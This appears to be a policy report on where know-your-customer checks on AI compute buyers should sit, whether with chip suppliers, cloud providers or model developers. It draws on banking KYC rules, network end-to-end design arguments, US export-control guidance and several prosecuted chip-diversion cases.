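# Where to check who is buying AI compute: chip suppliers, cloud providers or model developers

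## Who sells compute to whom, and what a know-your-customer check does

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends, then checks whether its later conduct fits. Banks have long run such checks to keep out criminal money. Their use for AI compute, the hardware and computing time needed to build and run AI models, is more recent. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check their largest AI customers, and a US rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to look into the customers of the data centers they supply. Chip suppliers and cloud companies are at different points in a long supply chain, and what each can learn about a customer depends a good deal on what it sells.

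### From chip designer to chatbot

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers and manufacturers to end users. Tracing a purchase requires dividing the hardware stages further, because a chip may have several owners before anyone uses it.

Nvidia's H100, for example, is an accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia designs the chip and contracts with a foundry, the Taiwanese company TSMC, to manufacture it. A packager, which may be the foundry or a separate firm, joins the bare silicon to its memory and connections. The designer is the customer in these contracts. A foundry's know-your-customer (KYC) check therefore examines designers, since a company barred from buying advanced chips could try to order its own. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025),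 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, set out procedures for foundries and packagers.

Nvidia then sells the finished accelerators, often to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which commonly fits eight of them into one machine. The server maker sells the machine to a data center operator, or to a distributor that sells it on to smaller buyers. The largest cloud companies also deal with Nvidia directly. Each of these sales transfers a physical object, and Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take a chip back after export or control what its new owner does with it.

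A cloud provider keeps its accelerators in a data center and rents out time on them, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer can log in from anywhere, runs its own software and pays by the hour. Export lawyers call this remote access. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

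Some cloud customers are resellers. They rent capacity in bulk and sublet it in smaller amounts, so the cloud provider has a contract with the reseller but not with the people whose programs run on its chips.

Model developers are another kind of customer. They rent computing time, or buy their own accelerators, to train models. Training means feeding a model a very large body of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Developers sell access to hosted models through an app or a software connection. Their customers send in text and get back answers, but they don't acquire chips or computing time to use as they like. These customers may also build products on the model and have users of their own.

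Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs accelerators, rents them out and trains its own models on them. In the last case there is no sale and no customer to check. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to monitor and record their own use of compute.

Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the chain of contracts for a given chip. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) describes an attempt to map the dependencies between AI companies from public sources. The researchers kept running into confidentiality clauses, and found that a company's press release and its securities filing could describe the same relationship differently. A seller knows its own contract, but it knows the next contract down the chain only if its customer provides the details.

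### The banking model

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks in banking follow international standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the Group of 7 set up in 1989. The standards (FATF 2012, with amendments up to 2025) require a bank to identify its customer, verify the identity from independent documents, find out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, understand what the account is for, and keep checking whether the transactions fit this information. A bank that cannot complete these steps must refuse or close the account. Banks must also keep their records for at least five years, report suspicions promptly to the national financial intelligence unit, and not tell the customer about the report.

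In the United States these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

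The table compares the banking steps with their counterparts for compute. The bank column follows FATF, with examples of risk from the interpretive note in *Recommendation 10* from CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart. The compute column draws on the requirements Egan and Heim sketch for cloud providers.

| Step | At a bank | At a seller of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Take the customer's name, legal form and address | Take the same, with proof of incorporation and a list of directors |
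| Verify | Compare with independent documents | Compare with company registries at home and abroad |
| Find the beneficial owner | Name the people who own or control the customer | Name those people, and trace the parent companies |
| Rate the risk | Ask what the account is for; look for nominee shareholders, needlessly complex ownership, payments from strangers | Ask what the compute is for; look for unclear funding, ties to a country of concern, orders far beyond what leading models need |
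| Monitor | Compare transactions with the customer's profile | Compare the amount and pattern of computing with the stated project |
| Report | Send suspicions to the financial intelligence unit | Send cases that match a government's high-risk profile to that government |

The columns match least well on ownership. FATF defines a customer's beneficial owners as the natural persons who ultimately own or control it, a definition Better Regulation reprints in guidance for banks. According to *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, from the US credit union regulator NCUA, an institution must name every individual who holds 25 percent or more of the customer, plus one who controls it, which gives between one and five names. US export controls on AI chips instead target companies that have their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in a country under a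 US arms embargo, including China.

Suppose a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders, none holding 25 percent, sets up a subsidiary in Singapore. A bank could correctly fill in the ownership form by naming only the subsidiary's manager, without mentioning the parent. FATF also expects banks to understand the ownership structure, so a careful bank would still find the parent. In a check on compute, "beneficial owner" has to cover the company at the top as well as the people behind it.

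Egan and Heim thought ownership details would be easy to get, because customers already have them on hand for their banks and government registries exist to check them against. That is now less true in the United States. In 2023 they could point to a coming federal requirement for US-registered companies to report their owners. In August 2026, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) reports, FinCEN permanently exempted domestic companies and announced that it would delete what they had already filed. Banks still have to run their own checks, but less often. A FinCEN order from February 2026 frees them from identifying a customer's owners again at each new account, and in November FinCEN proposed making the change permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) sees little value in collecting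 the same information repeatedly. That is fair as long as the information stays the same, but if a start-up takes on a new majority investor between two orders for accelerators, a compute seller that relies on the bank's file might miss the change.

Monitoring customers is also harder for compute sellers than for banks. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) describes a customer risk profile as a baseline. The bank records what it learns when the account opens and judges later activity against that, which it can do because it handles every payment itself. A company that sells a chip outright sees no later activity, and a cloud provider sees how many hours its customer uses but not necessarily what the customer runs.

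Banking has a precedent for checking a customer's customers. When a bank holds an account for a foreign bank, FATF requires it to assess the foreign bank's controls. If the foreign bank's clients can use the account directly, the first bank must also satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked them and can hand over the results on request. Applied to compute, this becomes a look-through check, in which a seller must find out who its customer's customers are. Versions of it have entered US chip policy. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, on licensed sales of chips to China, requires the company receiving the chips to run rigorous KYC procedures so that unauthorized parties cannot use them remotely. The analogy with banking is imperfect because a reseller of computing time usually has no supervisor. Foreign banks generally have a financial supervisor, and FATF tells a bank to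 consider the quality of that supervision.

### What a seller may be trying to find out

A seller may go through every row of the table to find out who the purchaser is, how much compute the purchaser controls, or what the purchaser is doing with it. The seller can establish identity mostly from documents, but needs some arithmetic for the other two.

One of the two units used to measure compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

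US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, which is also about 16,000 per chip.

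TPP measures how fast chips can compute, while FLOP measures the total computation done. At full speed, those 750 chips would need about 97 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model, but real clusters run well below full speed and so take longer. A buyer with a tenth of the chips could do the same training in ten times as long, so a limit on TPP and a limit on FLOP will not always catch the same buyers.

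A customer's purpose is harder to establish. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 140 billion FLOP per token for the example model. The 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that trained the model is also enough to process some 45 trillion tokens in ordinary use, and the bill for chip-hours would look much the same either way. Egan and Heim concede that a provider often cannot tell training from inference, and that some providers sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. They suggest going by the type of cluster and the way its chips are networked, which a customer usually specifies in its order. Large training runs need many chips in constant communication, while a developer can often spread inference over smaller groups. This clue is weaker now than it was in 2023, because developers now do much of their training by having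 a model generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the graded results, and generating the attempts is inference.

### What the check is for

How much each of these facts matters depends on what the check is for, and supporters of KYC for compute have at least three purposes in mind.

Some people want to enforce export controls, which are meant to keep AI computing power away from companies from restricted countries and others on government lists. They care most about who the purchaser is, including its ultimate parent company. Quantity matters where the law sets a limit. A prohibited purchaser is usually still unacceptable even if it plans an ordinary use for the chips.

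Others want the government to know about large training runs, whoever is behind them. For this purpose, the most important facts are that the run is training and how large it is. Officials need the name mainly so they know whom to contact. Most of the companies on record would be domestic and law-abiding.

A third group worries about the misuse of finished models. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a security firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so that it can repair them. An unknown organization in North Korea might ask for the same help, so a seller has to know both the request and who is making it. A threshold for large purchases would not catch such a request, because a thousand-token answer from the example model takes only about a seventh of a second on one H100 at full speed. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would also miss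 models that need little compute but raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

The same purchaser can look very different from one seller to the next. Chip exports to Southeast Asia in the mid-2020s are a case in point. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) tells it, companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the ranks of the leading importers. (BIS now maintains that such rentals had been unlawful since 2023.)

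Suppose the Singapore subsidiary from the earlier example has an account with a model developer, where its engineers ask for help with routine code that would not raise suspicion. It also rents 800 H100s from a data center in Malaysia, whose operator has asked for an ownership chart and found the Chinese parent at the top. Those chips total 12.8 million TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), supplying chips for such a customer now requires a US license above 12 million TPP. The company that sold the chips to the data center has a record of a Malaysian buyer and may never have heard of the subsidiary. It may also have refused an order from the Chinese parent the year before, but the operator would have no way of knowing that.

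## Deciding what the check must establish and testing a location against it

Designers of computer networks faced a similar problem when several parts of a system could do the same job but had different information. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark of MIT proposed a way to choose between them. Under their end-to-end argument, a function belongs where the knowledge needed to complete it is, and a version of it lower in the system is at best a partial aid. Their example is a file sent from one computer to another.

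### Sending a file without damage

A program on computer A reads a file from its disk and sends it over the network, which cuts it into packets and carries them to computer B. A program on B collects the packets and writes the file to its own disk. Saltzer and colleagues list what could go wrong. A disk may return bad data, software may make a mistake in copying, and a processor or memory chip may have a momentary fault. The network may lose, alter or repeat packets, and either computer may crash halfway through.

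One remedy is to strengthen each step separately. The network could attach a checksum (a short number calculated from the packet's contents) to every packet and resend any packet that no longer matches its checksum. This corrects only errors in the network. If a fault in A's memory damages the file before the network receives it, the network will calculate its checksums from the damaged data, and they will all match.

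The other remedy is to check the whole file once, at the end. Computer A keeps a checksum of the original. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the two checksums differ, A sends the file again. This comparison catches damage from any of the steps. The program needs it however good the network is, since a more reliable network only reduces the number of repeats.

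Programmers at MIT learned this from a faulty gateway, a machine that passes data between local networks. A checksum protected the data on each link, so they assumed the whole route was safe. But the data had no protection inside a gateway, and one gateway began to swap pairs of bytes, about once in every million bytes. Many source files for an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and it corrupted some of them. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

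Saltzer and colleagues still saw a use for checks on the links, because they reduce the number of attempts needed. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37 percent of the time, so the program needs fewer than three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 messages would arrive whole only about once in 23,000 attempts. Simple checks that cut the loss to one message in 100,000 would get the longer file through on the first attempt 99 percent of the time, though the final comparison would still be necessary.

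Whether such a partial check is worthwhile depends on how much work it adds and how much it saves. It adds work for every program that uses the network, including those that don't need it. The lower part of a system may also have less information than the program above it, and so perform the check less efficiently.

### From files to customers

Saltzer and colleagues wrote about computer systems, and this report extends their argument to KYC checks on compute. Here the chain of sales is the network, and each sale is a link where facts about the eventual user can be lost or changed. A supplier may correctly check a distributor, and the distributor may correctly check a data center, while neither looks at the data center's tenants. Both would then be in the same position as the MIT programmers, with a sound check on every link but a wrong result at the end.

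Applying the argument requires stating the function exactly. "Know your customer" is too vague, because it could refer to any of the purposes of these checks. Each purpose has to be restated as a claim that is either true or false, and these claims turn out to have different endpoints.

The first statement the check might have to establish is that no restricted-country company controls these chips. (Restricted-country companies are those that US chip controls target because of where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered.) Whoever decides what runs on a chip controls it. If the buyer uses the chips itself, the last sale determines who controls them. If the buyer rents them out, the renter controls them for as long as the contract runs, and if the renter is a reseller, control passes on again to its customer. The check must therefore extend to the contract that gives the final user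 access. If it only had to establish that no restricted-country company owns the chips, it would end at the last sale, and a supplier that deals directly with the final owner could complete it.

The 1984 paper gives a similar example from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, which notified the sender whenever it delivered a message to a computer. Saltzer and colleagues report that this notice was never very helpful, because applications needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message. Similarly, a delivery receipt from a data center in Malaysia confirms that the chips have arrived but doesn't show who is logging in to them.

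A second possible function of the check is to ensure that no training run above a certain size goes unreported. The model developer knows everything this requires, because it planned the run. A cloud provider knows only how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to rule out a large run but not to confirm one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 working at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of that size needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours. A provider that sold a customer one million hours knows that no such run took place entirely on its own chips. If it sold the customer four million, it cannot tell from the bill whether they went into one training run, several small ones or ordinary use.

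The third function is to prevent any hosted model from helping a particular attacker. This requires knowing the request, the answer and who is asking. The developer handles the request and the answer directly, and can ask users who they are. The chip supplier doesn't read the conversation, and the cloud provider usually doesn't either.

That statement applies only to hosted models. Gomes points out that anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models and run compressed versions on consumer hardware with freely available tools. No seller sees what these users ask, and no party at the end of the chain could do the check, so a KYC check cannot complete the function for these models, wherever it is placed.

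Saltzer and colleagues also found that the same data can call for different treatment. In a live telephone call, the network should pass on slightly damaged sound without delay, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone listening to a recorded message can't do that, so accuracy matters more than avoiding a short delay. Similarly, one rented cluster of accelerators may raise all three questions above, and the person who can answer one may know nothing about the others.

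### When the purchaser is the adversary

In the file transfer, the operators of both computers want the file to arrive intact and have no reason to lie about its checksum, but some buyers of compute do have a reason to lie. A company conducting a covert training run knows more about it than anyone else, but officials can hardly rely on the company to report itself.

The 1984 paper contains a case of this kind. A program that needs to keep its messages private should encrypt them itself, because leaving encryption to the network means trusting the network with the keys. But an organization may also worry that its own users will send out information they shouldn't. Saltzer and colleagues treat preventing this as a separate requirement, and they accept that automatically encrypting all traffic inside the network can help meet it. The organization can't rely on its users to meet this requirement,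 because they are the people it is guarding against.

David Clark, one of the three authors, later centered the argument on trust. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011), which he wrote with Marjory Blumenthal, describes a woman in St. Louis who has a file moved from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston and asks both for a checksum. Either computer could damage the file on purpose and still report the checksum of the intact original, and she might have no way to find out. A forged ownership chart works in much the same way, because the purchaser gives the answer it knows the seller wants.

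Clark and Blumenthal therefore revise the principle, placing a function wherever it can be trusted to work reliably, whether or not that is at the end. In their example of email, people don't trust everyone who writes to them, so many let a mail server along the way filter out spam and viruses. Unlike a single recipient, the server can compare messages sent to many people. A seller of compute can likewise compare its customers, and might notice that three new companies have given the same address.

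The revision leaves open whose trust counts, and the answer for customer checks differs from the answer for the Internet. Clark and Blumenthal would like users to choose which services to trust, but a buyer trying to evade a rule would use that freedom to pick the least careful seller. For a KYC check, the trust that counts is that of the government or other body that wants the check done. Clark and Blumenthal's discussion of government wiretapping is closer to this situation. Officials who want to intercept messages look for a server that the traffic must pass through, and it helps them if the user cannot switch to another.

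As a working rule, the customer check should therefore sit with the last party that sees the relevant fact and can be trusted to act on it. The search for that party starts where the fact is settled and moves back along the chain of sales. A purchaser with a motive to lie doesn't qualify, nor does a seller that would profit from hiding the fact and has no penalty to fear. The search stops at the first trustworthy party that observes the fact directly rather than relying on the purchaser's description. Going back further would only add handovers at which the information could change, as the bytes did in the gateway.

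Who can be trusted depends on the task. Clark and Blumenthal say that a person may trust a router to forward packets without trusting it to keep them secret. Similarly, an official might trust a cloud provider to count chip-hours accurately, since it bills by them, but not to turn away its largest customer. Trust also depends on the purchasers. If the aim is a register of large training runs and nearly all developers obey the law, the developers can report their own runs, and the provider's count is useful mainly for finding the few that don't report. Self-reporting would do very little to keep chips from companies that US law bars from having them.

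A check made away from the endpoint is less conclusive. Comparing checksums at the end of a file transfer settles whether the file is intact, but a seller one step back from a dishonest purchaser usually sees only part of what the purchaser knows, so it will miss some cases however careful it is.

Partial checks are also less effective against a buyer who is trying to avoid them. Network faults are accidental, so a check that catches 90 percent of them leaves only a tenth. But if 90 percent of distributors check ownership properly, a dishonest buyer can look for one of the others. The benefit then depends on how much expense, delay and risk this adds for the buyer. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. The US Department of Justice eventually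 broke it up. The paperwork requirements did not prevent the shipments, though they probably made them more expensive and gave investigators false documents to find.

Finally, the file-transfer program can leave its check until last because it can repeat a failed transfer. A chip seller can't get an exported chip back, so it has to finish its check before the handover, even if someone further along the chain will know more. A cloud provider has more room to act on later discoveries because it can cut off a customer mid-contract, although it can't recover a model that the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere.

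### What a refusal can achieve

Legal scholars have approached the question of where to place a check by asking who can prevent the harm. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without legal status.

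A seller of compute fits this description. It can prevent misuse mainly by refusing to sell, which works only under three conditions. The seller must be able to recognize a bad customer at a reasonable cost, and it must have a reason to give up the money. A provider that refuses a contract for 800 accelerators loses all the income from it, so it may need to fear a larger penalty for accepting. The customer must also have no equally good alternative. If ten providers offer the same service and only one refuses, the customer can switch to another with little delay.

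Under the end-to-end argument, the check belongs with the party that has the knowledge, while a gatekeeper needs both knowledge and the power to refuse. The two approaches lead to the same choice when one seller has both, but they differ when, for example, the maker of a scarce chip has great power over its buyers but has never heard of the eventual user, or when a company knows the user well but has many competitors selling the same thing. In such cases, a rule may have to get the information from one company to another before a refusal can be effective.

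*Death by AI* (Falco, 2020) offers an argument for using the point of greatest power anyway. Driverless vehicles, drones and other autonomous systems that share a city come from many manufacturers and have many operators. The network is the one thing they all have in common, so Falco proposes a separate network with safety functions built into it. He regards this as an exception to the end-to-end argument, justified by the danger to human life. He acknowledges that he doesn't yet know whether these are the right functions or what they would cost.

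Compute also has a common point, because a few suppliers serve a very large number of users. Falco's network would carry the messages its safety functions depend on, such as the positions of nearby vehicles or two conflicting claims to a parking space. But a chip supplier is not a party to the rental contracts its customers sign later. However few suppliers there are, a check at that point can use only the information the supplier receives.

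A seller with a duty to refuse customers also gains power over honest ones. *The New Gatekeepers* is about businesses that regulators require to police other businesses. Their contracts must let them inspect third parties and pressure or punish those that break the rules. This arrangement helps regulators who are short of resources, but if it is badly designed, it creates broad authority without accountability. A small research company wrongly turned away by a cloud provider might never learn why and might have nowhere to appeal. An assessment of a check should count such harms as well as the hours that compliance staff spend on it.

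### Acting where the problem lies

Another approach comes from Internet law. In *The Layers Principle*, Solum and Chung (2004) divide the Internet into six layers, with the content people exchange at the top, the physical cables at the bottom, and four layers of software in between. They argue that laws should respect the separation between layers and act as close as possible to the layer they are meant to affect. Distance is counted in steps from one layer to the next, so content and cables are five apart.

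Solum and Chung give the example of a country that cuts its physical links to the Internet to keep out pornography. The country also loses baseball scores and scholarly papers, and people can probably still get pornography by telephone or satellite. They argue that any regulation that crosses layers will, to some extent, block innocent uses and let through some of what it was supposed to stop.

A government would run into the same trouble if it denied accelerators to a whole country because a few residents might ask a model for help with a cyberattack. Hospitals and universities would lose access to chips, while the attackers could still get help through an account with a developer abroad. The layers principle and the end-to-end argument both favor placing this check at the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein take a similar view of AI policy in general. One of their seven design factors is that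 upstream interventions are blunter, and they expect lawmakers to get better results if they first identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it.

The layers principle is compatible with some checks on hardware. If a government wants to keep certain people or organizations from obtaining chips, a rule about chip sales acts at the layer where the problem occurs. The rule is less well suited to controlling who rents the chips and what those people ask a model to do.

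The two principles conflict over inspection. In Solum and Chung's account, a lower layer passes data along without examining it, and a rule requiring inspection needs a compelling justification. Requiring cloud providers to examine their customers' programs would break this separation between layers. The end-to-end argument would allow such inspection as a partial aid, which may be worth having if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

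Solum and Chung believed that their principle contained the whole end-to-end argument and added to it. The computer scientist Edward Felten disagreed in *Layers*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He thought they were right about the importance of layering but "on shakier ground" when they connected it with the end-to-end argument. He observed that engineers could have built a layered network with complicated functions at every point, but decided against it because of the end-to-end argument. Solum and Chung accepted that a future redesign of the Internet would need both principles.

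Felten's point is relevant to compute because a supply chain has stages but no designed layers. Engineers separated the layers of the Internet on purpose, so that anyone could build a new application without asking permission. The contract between a server maker and a data center has no such purpose, and if the two companies keep facts from each other, it is usually for commercial reasons. The number of stages between a rule and a harm is therefore a poor measure of how well the rule will work, though it is still sensible to ask how far apart they are and what innocent uses lie between them.

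### Five questions for a proposed location

These arguments lead to five questions about any place where someone proposes to put a check.

1. What fact must the check establish? The answer should be a statement that can turn out false, with a period of time attached. "No restricted-country company can run programs on these chips during this contract" is usable, while "the customer is trustworthy" is not.

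2. Who observes this fact directly? A party observes a fact directly if it learns it in the course of its own business, as a cloud provider learns how many hours it has sold. If it has to ask its customer, then the customer or someone further along the chain is the real observer.

3. Can the purchaser falsify the fact before it reaches this party? Documents are easier to forge than a meter reading, and an independent company registry is some protection against a false ownership chart. A meter is no help if the purchaser can divide its use among several accounts.

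4. Can this party refuse the sale or stop the service? The power has to exist at the time when the party learns the fact. The party also has to be willing to use it, and the purchaser must find it hard to go elsewhere.

5. What does a partial check here add for its cost? The benefit may be that it removes easy cases before they reach a more expensive check, or that it makes evasion slower and riskier. The cost includes delays for honest customers, wrongful refusals and any loss of confidentiality.

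The first question must be settled first because the other answers depend on it. The second and third concern knowledge, and the fourth concerns power. A location that does well on all of these can host the main check, while one that fails on any of them may still have a smaller role, depending on the answer to the fifth.

The questions also apply to companies outside the three usual locations, such as a freight company that carries accelerators abroad. Suppose the check must establish that a shipment will not end up under the control of a restricted-country company. The freight company can see the crates and the delivery address, but not who owns the company at that address or who will use the chips. The purchaser can falsify the shipping papers, as the smugglers did. The freight company can refuse to load the crates, but it has no influence over them after delivery.

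The chip supplier would therefore be a bad place for the main check. A partial check could still be worthwhile, since comparing the delivery address with a list of known data centers takes little effort. If the address turns out to be a rented storage unit, the supplier has good reason to hold the shipment and ask questions. This check would not show whether a hosted model is helping a particular attacker.

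## Checking buyers at the accelerator supplier

An accelerator supplier has its best chance to stop a bad purchase before the goods leave its warehouse. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) sets out what US officials would like suppliers to do at that stage. The bureau published it after finding several schemes to divert restricted chips. It contains eleven red flags (signs of possible prohibited use), seven recommended actions and a list of information to collect. Most of this is advice, but a supplier is legally prohibited from going ahead with a sale if it knows that a violation will follow, and it may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out.

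### From the order to the inspection

Suppose the Malaysian data center operator from the earlier example orders 100 servers, each with eight H100s. The server maker first checks the names and addresses of the company and its owners against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of barred parties. It also asks for a business license, looks up the date of incorporation and traces the ultimate parent company. BIS singles out companies founded after October 2022, when the United States first restricted these chips, because someone may have set them up to get around the restrictions.

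The server maker then asks the operator to sign an end-use statement saying whether it will use the servers itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out time on them. The operator also gives the delivery and installation addresses, names the next customer if it plans to resell, and promises to follow US export rules and pass the same duties on to its customers. For rentals, BIS suggests a further assurance about the companies that will train models on the servers, which is an early form of look-through check. Signing these statements doesn't prove they are true, but a false one may help prosecutors later.

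The supplier next compares the order with the customer's business. A freight forwarder or a shop has little use for 800 accelerators. The data center should confirm in writing that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building has enough power, cooling and space. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so this order needs about one megawatt before cooling. If the building can supply only a fifth of that, most of the servers are probably going somewhere else. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site or use an independent auditor.

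BIS also asks for additional scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers. Ten megawatts is enough for about 8,000 H100s, which at full speed could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two weeks. This threshold is too high to help with the November 2026 rule, because the Malaysian order would exceed the rule's limit of 12 million TPP at 1 megawatt.

The supplier watches for red flags throughout. The table groups the eleven that BIS added in 2025.

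| What the supplier examines | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Buying history | No advanced chips before October 2022, or a sharp rise in orders since then |
| Address | A home, with no other site for a large order; a location shared with or close to a listed party; a law office, virtual office or shipping company as the supposed end user; a country that requires a license |
| Online presence | Almost none, or suspicious differences between the English website and versions in other languages |
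| Destination and parent | An unknown installation address, or a headquarters the supplier cannot determine |
| Line of business | A recipient with no evident need for so many accelerators |
| Data center | No confirmation that it has the power, cooling or space |
| Users | No confirmation from a cloud provider that its users have their headquarters outside China |

A supplier that finds a red flag has to investigate it. If doubts remain, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises the supplier to ask for an official opinion or apply for a license. Some red flags apply to many honest customers. An AI company founded in 2023, for example, cannot have bought chips before October 2022. Refusing all such companies would mostly protect older ones from competition, but the warning will lose its value if suppliers get used to approving them. There is a much stronger reason to stop the sale if a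 new company also has an empty office and is funded by unknown parties abroad.

For some destinations, officials now examine the sale as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

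After shipment, the supplier confirms that the servers have reached the installation address, ideally by comparing their serial numbers with its records. A later inspection should check that they are still there. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would inspect customers' sites after delivery, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026), it did not say how it would enforce its new requirements or what the penalties would be.

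### What the supplier sees and what it loses

The supplier knows how many accelerators it sold, which type they were, who paid and where it sent them. This is most useful when a model developer builds its own cluster, because no cloud provider is involved and the supplier may be the only outside company that knows how large the cluster is. The supplier also learns this before training starts, and can work out the largest training run the accelerators could complete in a given time.

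The supplier knows much less once the buyer has the chips. The buyer can resell them under a contract that the supplier never sees, move them to another building or country, or rent them out. The law still applies to the chips after the supplier loses track of them. BIS regards even a change of user within one country as a transfer that may need a license, but it can enforce this only if someone notices the change.

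When Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and distributors, the final seller may be the only one that has met the buyer. If that seller and the buyer are both in the United States, their sale isn't an export, and the buyer becomes the exporter if it then ships the chips abroad. For this reason, BIS applies many of its red flags to domestic customers too.

A case in Florida shows how little a buyer may need to get past such a chain. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that they allegedly bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor and sent at least 50 H200s to China, along with batches of H100s. Prosecutors found that Janford had never completed a real-estate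 deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An estate agent ordering data center chips is an obvious red flag, but one of the accused was himself a vendor who supplied them. Nvidia told the press that its controls covered all transactions, including secondhand sales, but the charges suggest that they did not work well in this case.

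### Three diversion cases

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it dormant for a decade. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that he revived it in October 2024 and began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, using a vacant office suite as his base. By May 2025, he had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth and paid $53 million. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) adds that more than $50 million came by wire from people and companies with ties to China.

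Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license. He went to North Carolina to inspect the first batch, then described it in the shipping papers as "Computer Servers" and sent it to Hong Kong through Singapore. Other papers listed adapter cards. The screening of the buyer failed, since Hao Global had almost no assets and no history in the business but was placing orders worth tens of millions of dollars. BIS did not publish its new red flags until the month the scheme ended, but the questions they prompt about Hao Global were hardly new.

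Federal agents stopped 32 of the chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In May, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, SANDKYAN, and the next day agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. Prosecutors charged another man over the relabeling and link him to a Hong Kong logistics company that had sent money to Hsu. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of his chips reached China, and the US attorney said law enforcement had prevented about $100 million more from leaving. The $160 million that Gomes gives for this network therefore includes chips that never left the country.

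A much larger case concerns a US server maker that the indictment does not name but that is widely believed to be Supermicro, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that one of the server maker's founders and the general manager of its Taiwan office steered about $2.5 billion in orders through a company in Southeast Asia between 2024 and 2025, with false records naming that company as the end user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

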